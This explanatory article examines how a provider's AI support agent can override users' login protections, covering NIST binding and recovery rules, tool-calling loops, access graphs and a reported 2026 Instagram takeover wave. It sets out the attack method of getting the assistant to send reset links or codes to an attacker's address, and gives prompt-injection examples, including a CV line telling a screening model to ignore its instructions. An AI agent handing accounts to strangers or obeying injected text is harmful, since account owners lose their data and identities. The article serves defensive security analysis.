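# When a provider's own AI agent can bypass a user's login protections

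## How an online account is protected, and who can change the protection

An online account is a record that a company, the provider, keeps about one user of its service. It holds a username, some contact addresses, the user's data, and a list of the user's authenticators. An authenticator is something the user proves they know or have in order to log in, such as a password, a phone or a security key. Most of the familiar advice on account security concerns authenticators, such as choosing a long password, turning on a second login step, and never typing a code into a strange website. This advice addresses outside attackers, who have to get past the login page.

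The provider can also change the list itself. It needs to because users forget passwords and lose phones. For a long time, automatic reset pages and human support staff handled these changes, and providers now also let AI systems that chat with customers make them. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People’s Instagram* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 strangers took over Instagram accounts by asking one such system to change the email address on file. To see how a chat request can have that effect, it helps to follow one account from its creation and look at what the provider reads and writes at each step.

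### Opening the account and logging in

When a user, Ruth, opens an account with a photo-sharing service, the provider creates her record and enters her first authenticators in it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes detailed guidelines for this process, which are written for federal agencies but which companies may follow voluntarily. NIST calls the link between an authenticator and an account a binding. Under the guidelines, the provider must keep a record of every binding, with the date and time of each change, and should also note where the change came from, such as the IP address or device.

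The data a provider stores depends on the authenticator. For a password, it should store only a salted hash, which is the result of a one-way calculation on the password and a random value, so that a thief who copies the hash still has to guess the password. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* sets a minimum of 15 characters for a password used alone and eight for one used with a second authenticator.

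An out-of-band code is a code that the provider sends over a separate channel, typically by text message to a phone number it has stored. NIST requires the code to have at least six digits, expire within ten minutes and work only once. An authenticator app produces similar codes without any message. The app and the provider each store the same secret key and combine it with the current time to produce a code, and the provider checks whether the two codes match.

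Passkeys replace the shared secret with a pair of cryptographic keys. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance (the industry body behind passkeys), explains that the user's device generates the pair and keeps the private key, while the service stores only the public one. A cloud service can copy some passkeys among the user's own devices. At login, the provider sends a random challenge, the device signs it, and the provider checks the signature against the public key. Each passkey works only with the web domain that created it. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) notes that a lookalike site therefore receives nothing, whereas a fake login page can pass on a texted or app-generated code.

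Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires two different kinds of authenticator to log in, such as a password and a phone. Two of the same kind do not count. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* gives the example of a PIN and a password, which are both things the user knows.

At login, the provider mostly reads existing records. It looks up the bindings, confirms that whatever Ruth has presented matches one of them, and checks that the account is active. If so, it opens a session and gives her browser a session secret, usually in a cookie, so that she does not have to log in again at every click. If the attempt fails, the provider adds one to a failure count. NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failures before the provider must disable the authenticator. Someone who makes 100 guesses at a six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

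Many providers add risk-based authentication. They score a login by signals such as location and device, and require more proof when the score indicates high risk. This relies on another record, the history of how Ruth usually behaves. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) lists similar signals for monitoring a session that is already open, including typing rhythm, browser settings, geolocation and whether the IP address belongs to a block known for abuse. It also recommends checking for a recent SIM change or number transfer before texting a code.

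All of this is authentication, which checks who is asking. Temoshok and colleagues define authentication in terms of control over secrets, and a successful login gives reasonable assurance only that today's visitor is the same one who came before. A photo-sharing service seldom asks for a passport, so in its records Ruth is whoever has held Ruth's authenticators since enrolment.

Authorization is the decision about what that person may do. Ruth's login entitles her to change her own address and nobody else's. The distinction also applies to programs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) stresses that knowing which AI agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may carry it out on a given human's behalf. A customer-service program can prove its identity to the account database without establishing that the customer it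 is serving has any right to the account.

### Changing an address and getting back in

A year later, Ruth changes her email address. This small edit has large effects because consumer services often use the same address to send warnings about the account and the codes that let a user back in. The provider checks her session to confirm that she is logged in, may ask her to log in again, and sends a confirmation code to the new address. Once she enters the code, the provider saves the new address in her record.

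The code sent to the new address shows that someone can read mail there, but not that they own the account. All the evidence of ownership comes from the earlier login. If a provider skips that login, the code still looks like a security check, but anyone with a working mailbox can pass it.

NIST counts a new phone number for text codes as a new authenticator. Before a user adds any authenticator, NIST requires them to log in at the strongest level the account supports, or at the level the new authenticator will serve if that is lower. The provider must then notify the user by a route independent of the change. It also has to support at least two notification addresses per account and send these notices to all of them (postal addresses are mostly exempt). This makes it harder for a thief who controls one mailbox to hide the change from the owner.

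Then Ruth drops her phone in a lake, and she has forgotten her password. If one authenticator still worked she could log in with it and bind a replacement. With none left she needs account recovery, the procedure that restores access to a user who has lost an authenticator. Temoshok and colleagues recognize four general methods:

- a recovery code that she saved earlier, on paper for example;
- a code that the provider sends to a recovery address on file;
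- a code that the provider sends to a trusted friend or relative whom she named in advance;
- a repeat of the identity check from enrolment, if there was one.

Recovering an account with single-factor login takes one recovery code. With 2FA, it takes either two codes obtained by different methods, one code and an authenticator the user still has, or a repeat of the identity check. NIST bars email for login codes, partly because a thief may need only a password to open the mailbox, but permits it for recovery codes. These can stay valid for 24 hours if sent by email, but only ten minutes if sent by text message. Whatever the method, the provider reads an old entry in the record (a stored code, an address, a retained document), writes a new binding, and must send a notice.

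Every large service needs a path like this. The provider cannot recover Ruth's password from its hash and never had the private half of her passkey, so it cannot return what she lost. It can only bind a new authenticator to her account based on other evidence. Login defences add to the need for such a path, because a user whose authenticator has been disabled by the provider after too many wrong guesses has to bind it again. NIST therefore requires providers to support at least one of the four methods.

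Some users will also have lost their saved codes and access to their old mailbox. For them, a provider may add its own recovery method, such as "interaction with a CSP agent", the example in the NIST guidelines. CSP stands for credential service provider, NIST's term for the company in this role. The provider has to base the method on a risk analysis and document it. The word "agent" could refer to a person or a program.

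The person or software that performs such a recovery holds override authority, the power to change or skip an account's protections without the owner's credentials. The holder may be software that applies fixed rules or an employee with administrator access. If nobody and no software held this authority, a user in Ruth's position would lose the account permanently.

### How a support agent acts on an account

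A support agent is an AI system that talks to customers and can act on accounts through software tools. It is built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, and text alone does not change a database. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model writes a structured request, and other software carries it out.

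1. The provider's software sends the model the customer's message, the provider's instructions, and a list of available tools. Each tool has a name, a description and some parameters to fill in. "Send reset link", for instance, might have one blank for the account and one for the address.
2. The model either replies in words or chooses a tool and fills in the blanks, using what the customer wrote or what an earlier tool call returned.
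3. Ordinary software receives the request and executes it, with credentials that belong to the provider.
4. The result goes back to the model, which can call another tool or write an answer to the customer.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a similar guide, describes the same loop. Its suggested tools include one that looks up account details for a given user ID and one that issues refunds.

The authorization decision could be made at step 2, when the model chooses a tool, or at step 3, when the software handles that choice. Surapani and colleagues count only the second as authorization. In their account, the model proposes an action, and the surrounding system must still establish who is involved, decide whether policy allows the action, and enforce that decision. But the loop can run without any of this. If the software executes every well-formed request, the model's choice of tool is the only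 decision in the process.

Account protection also depends on whether the code or the model supplies the address for a reset link. The link can go only to the address on file if the code supplies it, but wherever the customer asks if the model does. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model supply values that their code already knows. In its example, the refund tool has no parameter for the order number because the code passes it in. The guide presents this as a way to reduce the model's work.

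Strangers can write to these systems, and the best-known way of abusing that access is prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In an example from The Record, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. In a support chat, the text might pose as a notice from the provider that the identity check is complete. This works because a model receives its instructions and the data it has to process as one stream of text. Developers can train a model to give priority to the operator's instructions, or mark the rest as data, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes these measures as overlays on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

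A plain request that the model should have refused is different from prompt injection. "Please link my new email address to this account" contains no disguised command, and if the provider never told the model to demand proof of ownership, a model that complies has not disobeyed any instruction. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that the Instagram takeovers hardly qualified as prompt injection for this reason. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, uses a broader sense that covers any prompt that tricks the model into doing something it shouldn't, which could include many plain requests. The narrower sense is more useful here because the two failures need different fixes. A filter that searches messages for hidden instructions will not catch a plain request to link a new address.

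An "insider" here is any person or program that acts with the provider's authority, whatever its intentions. The word usually suggests a crooked employee, but motive matters less than authority for an account's safety. A clerk who takes a bribe, an honest clerk whom a caller has fooled, and a support agent that fills in the wrong address can all leave the same new entry in Ruth's record, which the login page then relies on. Surapani and colleagues reason similarly about AI agents, with the working assumption that language models are unreliable when it comes to authorization, without supposing malice.

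Suppose a stranger writes to an AI support agent, and the agent replaces the address on Ruth's account with the stranger's. The stranger requests a reset code, receives it, enters it and chooses a new password. The login page works correctly, because it checks the code against the record, and the record now lists the stranger's address. One diagnosis is that the software behind the agent lacked an ordinary check. Another is that the agent had authority that the person instructing it did not, a pattern security researchers call the confused deputy. A third is that the model was not trained and supervised well enough to refuse. A fourth is that the provider should not have let any insider override the user at all. Each diagnosis leads to a different redesign, so choosing a redesign depends on identifying what failed.

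## What each login safeguard assumes about the provider

A login check compares what a visitor presents with what the provider has on record, so it is only as reliable as the record. The table below shows, for five common safeguards, what a successful check establishes, which entry it depends on, and which edits would make the check worthless.

| Safeguard | What success proves | Entry it relies on | What an insider could do |
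|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The visitor knows the account's current password | Salted hash of the password | Set a new password, or send a reset link to someone else |
| Texted or emailed code | The visitor can read messages at one number or address | Phone number or email address | Replace the number or address |
| Authenticator app | The visitor has the secret key inside the app | The provider's copy of the same key | Enrol a stranger's app, or copy the key and compute codes |
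| Passkey | The visitor's device holds a particular private key | The matching public key | Add a public key whose private half a stranger holds |
| Change notification | Nothing about the visitor, but the owner gets a chance to object | Notification addresses | Replace the addresses first, or never send the notice |

An insider can misuse these entries by reading them or by changing them. Reading a password hash or a public key is not enough to log in, but anyone who reads an authenticator app's shared key can compute valid codes. Temoshok and colleagues therefore require providers to restrict access to shared keys to the software components that need them. They don't require public keys to be secret, but they require providers to protect both public and shared keys against modification.

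None of the five safeguards protects a user if someone changes the provider's login records. Suppose an insider adds a second passkey to Ruth's account, and its private key is on a stranger's phone. When the stranger visits the genuine site, the phone signs the challenge and the signature matches a public key in Ruth's record, so the stranger gets in even though Ruth's own private key has never left her device. At the highest of its three assurance levels, NIST requires public-key cryptography so that a break-in at the provider does not expose users' login secrets. This protects Ruth's private key from theft, but it doesn't prevent an insider from adding another key to her record.

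Texted codes also depend on a second company. The provider stores a phone number, and the mobile operator decides which SIM card receives the messages. NIST's examples of social engineering include an attacker who persuades the operator to redirect the victim's phone. The operator's support staff can therefore undermine any account that relies on a texted code. Codes sent by text message or voice call are the only method NIST currently classes as restricted. A provider that uses them must offer an unrestricted alternative, warn users about the risk, and have a plan in case NIST stops accepting the method.

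A change notification does not block the change, and it helps only if the owner receives and reads it in time. Risk-based authentication can interrupt a suspicious login, but an edit by a support tool is not a login, so it may never receive a risk score.

### What a code sent to an address proves

Suppose someone asks to reset the password on Ruth's account, and the provider emails a six-digit code. Whoever enters the code has shown that they can read mail at that address. Whether this is also evidence that they are entitled to use Ruth's account depends on how the provider got the address.

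- Ruth added the address two years ago while logged in. The code links Friday's visitor to the person who controlled the account two years ago, which is what the provider wanted to know.
- The visitor typed the address into the chat on Friday. The code links the visitor to a mailbox of the visitor's own choosing, and nothing links that mailbox to the account.
- The address is the one on file, but a support agent put it there on Thursday at a stranger's request. The provider sends the code to the address in its record, as it should, and the stranger receives it.

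Control of an address is evidence of account ownership only if the provider bound the address to the account before the reset request and had good grounds for doing so. Reset software that doesn't check binding dates will treat an address added two years ago the same as one added a few days ago. NIST already requires providers to record when they bind an authenticator. A provider that also recorded when it bound each address could refuse to send recovery codes to any address added within the past week.

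NIST calls a code that checks a newly entered address a confirmation code, and one that restores access to an account a recovery code. Temoshok and colleagues require a confirmation code to have the same characteristics as a recovery code, and they class neither as authentication. The two are easy to confuse because the customer enters six correct digits in both cases. To determine what a correct code proves, a support agent or the software around it must have information about where the address came from.

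Global News described a video of an apparent Instagram takeover that fits this pattern. In the video, the chatbot says it has emailed a code to the address the hacker supplied. The hacker types the code into the chat and can then reset the victim's password. This doesn't require a faulty code, because the hacker controlled the new mailbox.

This failure can happen without AI. In January 2024 GitLab, which makes a platform for storing and developing software, disclosed that its password-reset emails could go to an unverified address. The company gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw was in ordinary reset software, so an attacker did not need to talk to anyone.

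An old binding between an authenticator and an account may still be a bad one. *Pre-hijacked accounts* (2022) examines security failures in how websites create accounts. For example, an attacker might open an account with Ruth's email address before she does and add his own authenticator. If she later takes over the account with a password reset and the provider keeps his authenticator, his binding will be older than any of hers. The date of a binding is useful evidence, but someone must also have checked the binding when it was new.

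### Which of NIST's rules presuppose an honest provider

NIST's rules for out-of-band codes assume that the stored phone number is correct, but are otherwise fairly strict. The code must travel over a separate channel, and the user must transfer it between channels, for instance by reading it off a phone and typing it into a browser. NIST no longer accepts a prompt that the user simply approves, because attackers had learned to send prompts repeatedly until the user approved one to make them stop.

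The binding rules help keep the phone number correct by requiring a login before it changes and an independent notice afterward, but the provider's own software has to enforce them. If a support tool can write a new number into the record without a login, the code will go to the wrong phone, even though it still has six digits, expires in ten minutes and travels over a separate channel.

Recovery is the permitted exception to the login requirement, and Temoshok and colleagues call it the weak point in many authentication mechanisms. They say this is partly because call centres are expensive, so providers turn to cheaper and often less secure methods. Their rules leave some doubt about what a support agent may do. One passage allows a provider to add its own recovery method, such as a conversation with an agent, based on a risk analysis. A later passage lists the recovery codes and other evidence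 that a provider must require, but does not include such a conversation.

On a strict reading, a support agent may guide Ruth through recovery but may not waive the codes. On a looser reading, the provider can use its own risk analysis to justify a separate method, and so decides how much proof is enough. The strict reading seems to fit the text better because the later passage is worded as a requirement, but the provider applies the rule to itself under either reading.

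The rules bring the owner back into the process mainly by requiring notices. Each notice must clearly explain what to do if the recipient did not make the change. NIST also considered the case where a thief controls the mailbox that receives the recovery code. If that mailbox is the only notification address other than a postal one, the provider must also send a letter.

These precautions are less effective against an insider. NIST gives binding an authenticator and recovering an account as examples of events that require a notice. It does not mention edits to the list of notification addresses, so an insider could edit the list first and later notices would go to a stranger. An owner who receives a notice and objects has to contact the provider, perhaps through the same support agent that made the change.

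The guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues list 16 threats to authenticators, the last of which is a trusted insider who proves untrustworthy, such as a customer support representative who colludes with an attacker. A second table pairs threats with countermeasures but has no row for insiders. The nearest advice, under social engineering, is to avoid authenticators that expose third parties such as customer service agents to manipulation.

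NIST's assurance levels grade how hard it is for someone to pass as the user at login, and do not account for the people and programs that can rewrite the user's account record. Part of the reason is that NIST covers general security separately. It requires providers to adopt controls from another of its catalogues, or from an equivalent standard, and that catalogue includes limits on what each employee can do. A few of the authentication rules also help against a prying insider, such as those that require providers to hash passwords and saved recovery codes.

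### The support agent as an alternative route

An account access graph is a diagram of everything that can open an account. Sven Hammann and other computer scientists introduced the model in 2019. Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I’m Surprised So Much Is Connected*, later used it to map and discuss the accounts of 20 people. Formally, it is a directed graph G = (V, E, C):

- V is a set of points, which stand for accounts, devices and credentials;
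- C is a set of colours;
- E is a set of coloured arrows between points, so that E ⊆ V × V × C.

An arrow from a phone to an account means the phone helps to open that account. Arrows of the same colour leading to an account form one route, and an attacker needs everything on that route to get in. Different colours mark alternative routes, so an attacker needs to complete only one.

Hammann and colleagues describe an email account that opens with a password and can also be recovered by text message. The owner's phone displays the full text of messages on its lock screen, so a thief who steals the locked phone can recover the account without knowing the password or the phone's PIN. Hammann and colleagues call this a backdoor, meaning that a particular attacker can break in with the help of a recovery method but could not do so through the primary login alone.

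Their study considers attackers who can intercept text messages, obtain passwords, guess weak secrets such as security questions, or steal devices. A support agent suggests one more, an attacker who has none of these abilities and can only write messages in a chat window. If Ruth uses a password and a phone to log in, and a support agent can hand over the account by itself, her graph reduces to this:

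account = (password AND phone) OR support agent

Ruth chooses what goes inside the brackets, so she could replace the phone with a passkey. She did not add the last arrow and probably cannot remove it. Radomirović points out in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* that the industry shapes these graphs when it introduces or removes login and recovery options.

The graphs also support a simple scoring rule. Büttner and Gruschka (2024) applied it to real accounts in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, rating each authenticator low, medium or high. A route that needs several authenticators gets the score of the strongest, because an attacker must defeat all of them. If an account has several routes, its score is that of the weakest route, because an attacker needs only one.

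In January 2023, Büttner and Gruschka surveyed 94 Google users and 91 Apple users about their settings. No Google account scored high, and most scored low, even though 68% of the Google users had turned on a second factor. The main reason was the recovery email address, which 76 of the 94 had set up. The researchers gave every such address a low score as a worst-case assumption, so the result partly reflects that choice, but it still shows how one recovery setting can determine the score for a whole account.

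Two Apple accounts scored high, but the scores don't account for Apple's option to recover an account through customer service. Büttner and Gruschka left this option out of the model because the graphs could not easily represent or evaluate it. It may be very secure or very insecure, and a user can't tell which from the score or from her own security settings.

Some invented numbers show how much the missing route can matter. Suppose that 0.1% of attackers could get through Ruth's login and 2% could talk the support agent into handing over the account. If every attacker tries both, and success at one is independent of success at the other, about 2.1% get in (1 − 0.999 × 0.98 = 0.02098). Making the login impossible to defeat would lower that to 2%, while leaving the login unchanged and halving the success rate against the agent would lower it to about 1.1%.

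Assuming that the two routes are independent makes little difference here. The total would be 2% if everyone who could beat the login could also fool the agent, and 2.1% if nobody could do both. Assuming a steady success rate is a more serious simplification. A flaw in reset software tends to work for everyone who has heard about it, so the success rate for the support route could be close to zero one day and very high the next.

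The same trade-off appears where accounts hold cryptocurrency. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for recovering lost cryptographic keys, found that helpers, backup authenticators and institutional procedures can prevent permanent loss but also make phishing, collusion and insider abuse possible. In its coding of failures, loss of access and theft each appear in 16 entries. A provider deciding whether to remove the extra route therefore has to weigh takeovers against lockouts.

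### When the agent cannot touch the second factor

A provider can also keep the support agent and give it less authority. Suppose the agent can reset Ruth's password but cannot remove or replace her second factor. Its arrow then leads to the password instead of the account:

account = phone AND (password OR support agent)

To continue the invented example, suppose 0.1% of attackers get past the login because 10% can obtain the password and, independently, 1% can get past the phone check. The agent still gives in to 2% of attackers and resets the password for them. The share with a working password, by theft or by reset, rises from 10% to 11.8%. Only 1% of those also get past the phone check, so about 0.12% of attackers take over the account, compared with 2.1% before.

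In this version, if everyone who could get past the phone check could also fool the agent, 1% would get in, roughly eight times as many as if the two abilities were independent. This overlap is plausible. An attacker who has redirected Ruth's phone number receives her login codes, and may also convince a support agent that uses the number to check who she is. Büttner and Gruschka found that users often have their second factor and their recovery method on the same device.

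A flaw in GitLab let attackers reset the passwords of users with 2FA but not take over their accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Critical GitLab flaw allows account takeover without user interaction, patch quickly! (CVE-2023-7028)* (2024). Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, likewise states that intruders who reset an Instagram password could log in if the owner had not enabled 2FA. However, Global News described its video as appearing to show a hacker bypass 2FA.

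A second factor protects an account only as long as nobody at the provider will remove it on request. In *We've Disabled MFA for You*, Amft, Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2023) tried to regain access to their own accounts on 71 websites without the second factor, and only 10 of the sites required either the original factor or the recovery procedure they had set up. Replacing the factor is as bad as removing it. If Ruth receives her codes by text message, an agent that can edit her phone number can have them sent to someone else.

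NIST's rules are stricter about adding an authenticator than about removing one. To add one, the user must log in and the provider must send a notice. When a user asks to remove one, the provider has to judge, based on risk, whether the request is genuine, and NIST recommends a notice but doesn't require it. Temoshok and colleagues reason that leaving a compromised authenticator active usually does more harm than removing a good one by mistake. This makes sense for a stolen phone, which the owner wants to cut off quickly. But once the phone is removed from Ruth's record, her account has only a password, and NIST requires just one code to recover the account instead of two pieces of evidence. If the agent can report phones lost as well as reset passwords, it can again hand over the whole account to an attacker, and in the example the share of attackers who succeed rises back to about 2.1%.

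## The Instagram takeovers of April and May 2026

In December 2025 Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, announced that it was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook that could help users recover an account, update settings or manage a profile. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) also reported that the company's systems had become better at recognizing a user's usual device and locations, and that a locked-out user could now record an optional selfie video as further proof of identity. Meta said the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% that year in the US and Canada.

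Users had long complained that they could not reach a human at Meta when they lost an account, according to Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). The journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2026), quoted a blog that said recovering a valuable Instagram account took weeks.

On March 19, 2026, Meta extended the assistant to Instagram and to every country where its Meta AI chatbot was available. Meta (2026) promised users "a solution — not just a suggestion", typically in under five seconds, and advertised actions that included resetting passwords, updating profile settings and managing privacy settings. Meta's *Customer support*, an undated product page, also lists setting up 2FA, changing contact information and helping a user regain access, all of which directly affect account security.

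It is less clear which of these powers the assistant had on Instagram that spring. Meta wrote in its March announcement that the assistant could act on requests within Facebook "and in the future, on Instagram". But Meta had already begun to offer it to people who could not log in to either app, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada. Because these people had not logged in, Meta had no session to tie the person in the chat to an account.

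### How a reset link reached a stranger

Meta gave its fullest explanation in its June 5 letter to state attorneys general. In it, Meta calls the system High Touch Support (HTS) and describes it as an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram. Meta does not use the name "Meta AI support assistant" in the letter, but press reports treat the two as the same system, and the file name of the copy sent to Maine includes "Meta AI Support Tool Incident".

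A person who contacted HTS could ask for a password reset link and give an email address to receive it. The system should have compared that address with the one on the account and refused the request if they differed. Instead, it sent the link to whatever address the person gave. Whoever opened the link could choose a new password. Meta said the tool itself had worked as intended and blamed the missing comparison on a bug in a separate code path.

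According to Krebs on Security, the hackers released a demonstration video on Telegram, a messaging service, in which the attacker asks to link a new address and then receives a one-time code. Meta's letter, by contrast, mentions a reset link but not a code or a newly linked address. The news site TechCrunch verified that the mailbox shown in the video had received the code, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*.

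It remains uncertain whether the system also saved the attacker's address in the account record. If it did not, the owner's address stayed on file and the owner could have used it to reset the password again. The letter and the video may both be accurate, since HTS may have handled different requests differently.

Attackers also disguised their location to appear near the account's owner. MacRumors (2026) inferred that Meta was using location to verify ownership, and pointed to the company's earlier claim about recognizing familiar places. Meta has not confirmed this, and its letter doesn't discuss location. If Meta did treat location as evidence of ownership, it was poor evidence for the accounts most worth stealing, because anyone can look up where a celebrity or company is based.

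No Meta employee or contractor took part in these chats, according to TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026). In the first news report on the takeovers, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, several victims said they had no way to take their problem to a human.

### How many accounts, and for how long

The figure of 20,225 comes from a form that Meta filed in Maine, reproduced in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). It is the total number of people affected, including 30 in Maine. The form dates the breach to April 17, 2026 and its discovery to May 31, 44 days later. Meta entered no end date. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* treats April 17 as the start of the attacks, which is the natural reading because people were still using the method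 at the end of May.

The flaw may be older. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. They may have talked about it for weeks before anyone used it, or Meta may have missed the earliest cases. Word then spread across several Telegram channels on May 31, the day Meta says it discovered the problem.

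Meta's total is an upper bound, and it covers only one group of users. In its letter to Nebraska, where it counted 37 users, Meta explains that it included people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had not enabled 2FA, and whose account an unauthorized party had probably entered. Meta adds that some of these accounts "may have been accessed legitimately" by their owners. This is plausible because HTS was meant to help people who were locked out. An owner who had lost an old mailbox would have had good reason to give a new address, and the faulty system would have sent a link there too.

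Some press reports omitted this qualification. This Week in Security wrote that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people that their accounts had been compromised, although Meta's figure was a maximum. SecurityWeek followed Meta's wording more closely, reporting that roughly 20,000 accounts may have been hacked and that the true number could be smaller.

But the total could also understate how much attackers did with the tool. It leaves out users with 2FA whose passwords the attackers reset, and it would leave out any takeovers before April 17.

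The total probably covers users in many countries. Maine and Nebraska have about 3.4 million people between them, and Meta counted 67 affected users there, or about 20 per million. At that rate, the whole United States would have roughly 6,700, a third of the total. This estimate is rough because it relies on two small states, but it suggests that the attacks reached well beyond the US and Canada, the only countries where Meta had said in March that it was offering the assistant to locked-out users.

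### Whose accounts the attackers took

Reporters connected several well-known accounts with the flaw:

- the Obama White House account, which had not posted since 2017;
- the account of John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force;
- the account of Sephora, a chain of beauty shops;
- the account of Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta.

The evidence is stronger for some accounts than for others. Intruders got into the Obama account and posted a pro-Iranian image. Meta confirmed that hack to the celebrity news site TMZ but didn't explain how it happened, Engadget reports. According to TechCrunch, Meta also disputed that the account was a victim of the chatbot attacks. Both statements could be true if the intruders used another method. However, the Telegram account that published the video also linked to screenshots of the defaced accounts and said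 that hackers had used the chatbot to hijack valuable usernames.

Wong's own description fits the reset flaw better. She told followers on X that someone had changed her password without her knowledge and that she had received several reset requests. She told Reuters that it took her about five to ten minutes to get the account back. Most victims lacked a former employee's knowledge of the company, and some were locked out with nobody to contact.

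Many of the other targets were short usernames that collectors buy on a grey market, such as common first names or country names. The hackers claimed the names they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars in total, a figure Krebs on Security repeats as an allegation. Thieves had stolen such names for years, but TechCrunch points out that they previously had to phish the owner, take over a phone number or bribe a telecoms employee.

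### Did two-factor authentication hold?

Several early reports described the attackers bypassing 2FA. MacRumors wrote that Meta's support system appeared to have bypassed it in some cases. IBTimes UK stated the bypass as fact in its headline, *Instagram Hackers Bypass Two-Factor Authentication Using AI Video Generators*, and Global News interpreted the video it described as showing a 2FA bypass.

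But the hackers who released the Telegram video said their method failed against every account with multi-factor authentication, a term that includes 2FA. Krebs on Security concluded that even a texted code, the weakest option Instagram offered, would probably have stopped them. Meta took the same position in its letter. On June 10 Engadget corrected its article to say that attackers had targeted protected accounts with password resets but had not compromised them.

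Part of the disagreement may come from the word "bypass". If a support tool lets someone reset the password on an account with 2FA without the second factor, that person has bypassed 2FA during recovery but still has to get past it at login. A screenshot or video of a successful reset could therefore look like a complete takeover even if the person never managed to log in.

The hackers' admission deserves some weight because they were advertising their method and the usernames they had stolen, and would have gained more by claiming that the method worked on everyone. Meta agrees with them, although it had the opposite incentive, since a failure of 2FA would have made the incident look worse.

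The evidence against them consists mainly of complaints from users. Shacks Technology (2026), an anonymous blog, relays claims from people who said they lost access despite having enabled 2FA and passed a facial scan. A later article, IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'* (2026), reports that some researchers believed attackers had taken protected accounts. These users may have lost access for another reason. TechCrunch cautions that it is hard to know whether all the accounts fell to the same technique, and a thief who had taken over a victim's phone number could have received the login codes. Meta also required a security check on every account it thought might be affected, and an owner who could not pass it might have blamed a hacker.

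Meta's total of 20,225 includes only users without 2FA, so it cannot show whether attackers also entered accounts with 2FA. A more useful figure would be the number of accounts with 2FA that a stranger logged in to after a reset through HTS, which Meta has not published.

On the present evidence, 2FA probably stopped this method. If so, HTS was like the support agent in the earlier example, which could reset Ruth's password but had no access to her phone. However, Meta's product page listed setting up 2FA and changing contact information among the assistant's current or planned abilities, and either one could have undone that protection.

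Reports that attackers faked selfie videos remain unconfirmed. According to MacRumors, Meta asked some people for a selfie and attackers used AI to get around the request. This is possible, since Meta had introduced selfie videos as a recovery option in December, but the company's letter does not mention selfies. It would also be a different kind of failure, because a convincing fake defeats an identity check that the provider carries out, while the letter describes a system that failed to compare addresses.

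### Meta's response and the months that followed

Meta says it disabled HTS on May 31, the day it discovered the attacks, and removed the faulty code path from use. It also cancelled every outstanding reset link the path had generated. On June 1, its spokesman Andy Stone said on X that the company had resolved the issue and was securing affected accounts.

On Tuesday more people reported that hackers had taken their accounts. TechCrunch reported that members of a Telegram channel were still offering usernames for sale and claimed that the method still worked. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* went further, stating that hijackings were continuing a day after Meta had declared the problem fixed.

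If Meta had switched the tool off on Sunday, the same method could not have worked on Tuesday. Some victims may have noticed a weekend takeover late, and people selling stolen usernames have reasons to exaggerate. Meta added to the confusion by sending password reset emails after securing accounts on Monday, and Stone warned that some users would receive reset notifications or have to answer security questions. Quinlan (2026), in *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password. Here's What to Do*, describes receiving two texted login codes on June 2 and attributes them to hackers. That may be correct, but the codes alone don't show who requested them or whether that person used HTS. A second flaw is still possible, and Meta's letter would not necessarily have covered it.

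Owners of affected accounts had to authenticate again before using them, and Meta told them to choose new passwords. An intruder with an open session would have faced the same check. Meta wrote that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had seen. The intruders could have read direct messages, contact details, dates of birth and account activity, and might have reached linked services.

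When people on X claimed that the hack had exposed world leaders' private messages, Stone called this "totally false", IBTimes UK reports. He could have been right if no leader's account was affected, but the company gave no general assurance about anyone's messages in its later letter.

Meta was slower to contact users than to disable the tool. According to Quinlan, Wong complained that Meta told users nothing directly until the press had reported the story. Some victims then received emails about "suspicious activity" on their accounts. According to the Maine filing, the date for formal notices was June 19, almost three weeks after the discovery, and Meta offered no identity-theft protection. By then, Meta's share price had already fallen by more than 5%, a drop Reuters linked to the incident.

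Meta promised not to bring HTS back until the system checked any email address a person gave against the information already on the account before starting a password reset. It also said it was reviewing similar recovery procedures across its other services. In September 2026 its product page still advertised password resets and help with regaining access, but the page described the support assistant as a whole and still listed these actions as "coming soon to Instagram", so it does not show that HTS had returned. By early December Meta appeared not to have announced a relaunch, and no lawsuit or regulator's inquiry specifically about the takeovers appeared to be public.

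## The view that an ordinary check was missing

Meta said its support tool "functioned as intended" in the Instagram takeovers and blamed a bug elsewhere that skipped an address comparison. By this explanation, the AI had almost no role. Meta had reason to prefer it, since a forgotten comparison sounds less alarming than an AI system that gives accounts away, but it may still be correct. One way to judge the explanation is to change one part of the system at a time and see whether the attack would still work.

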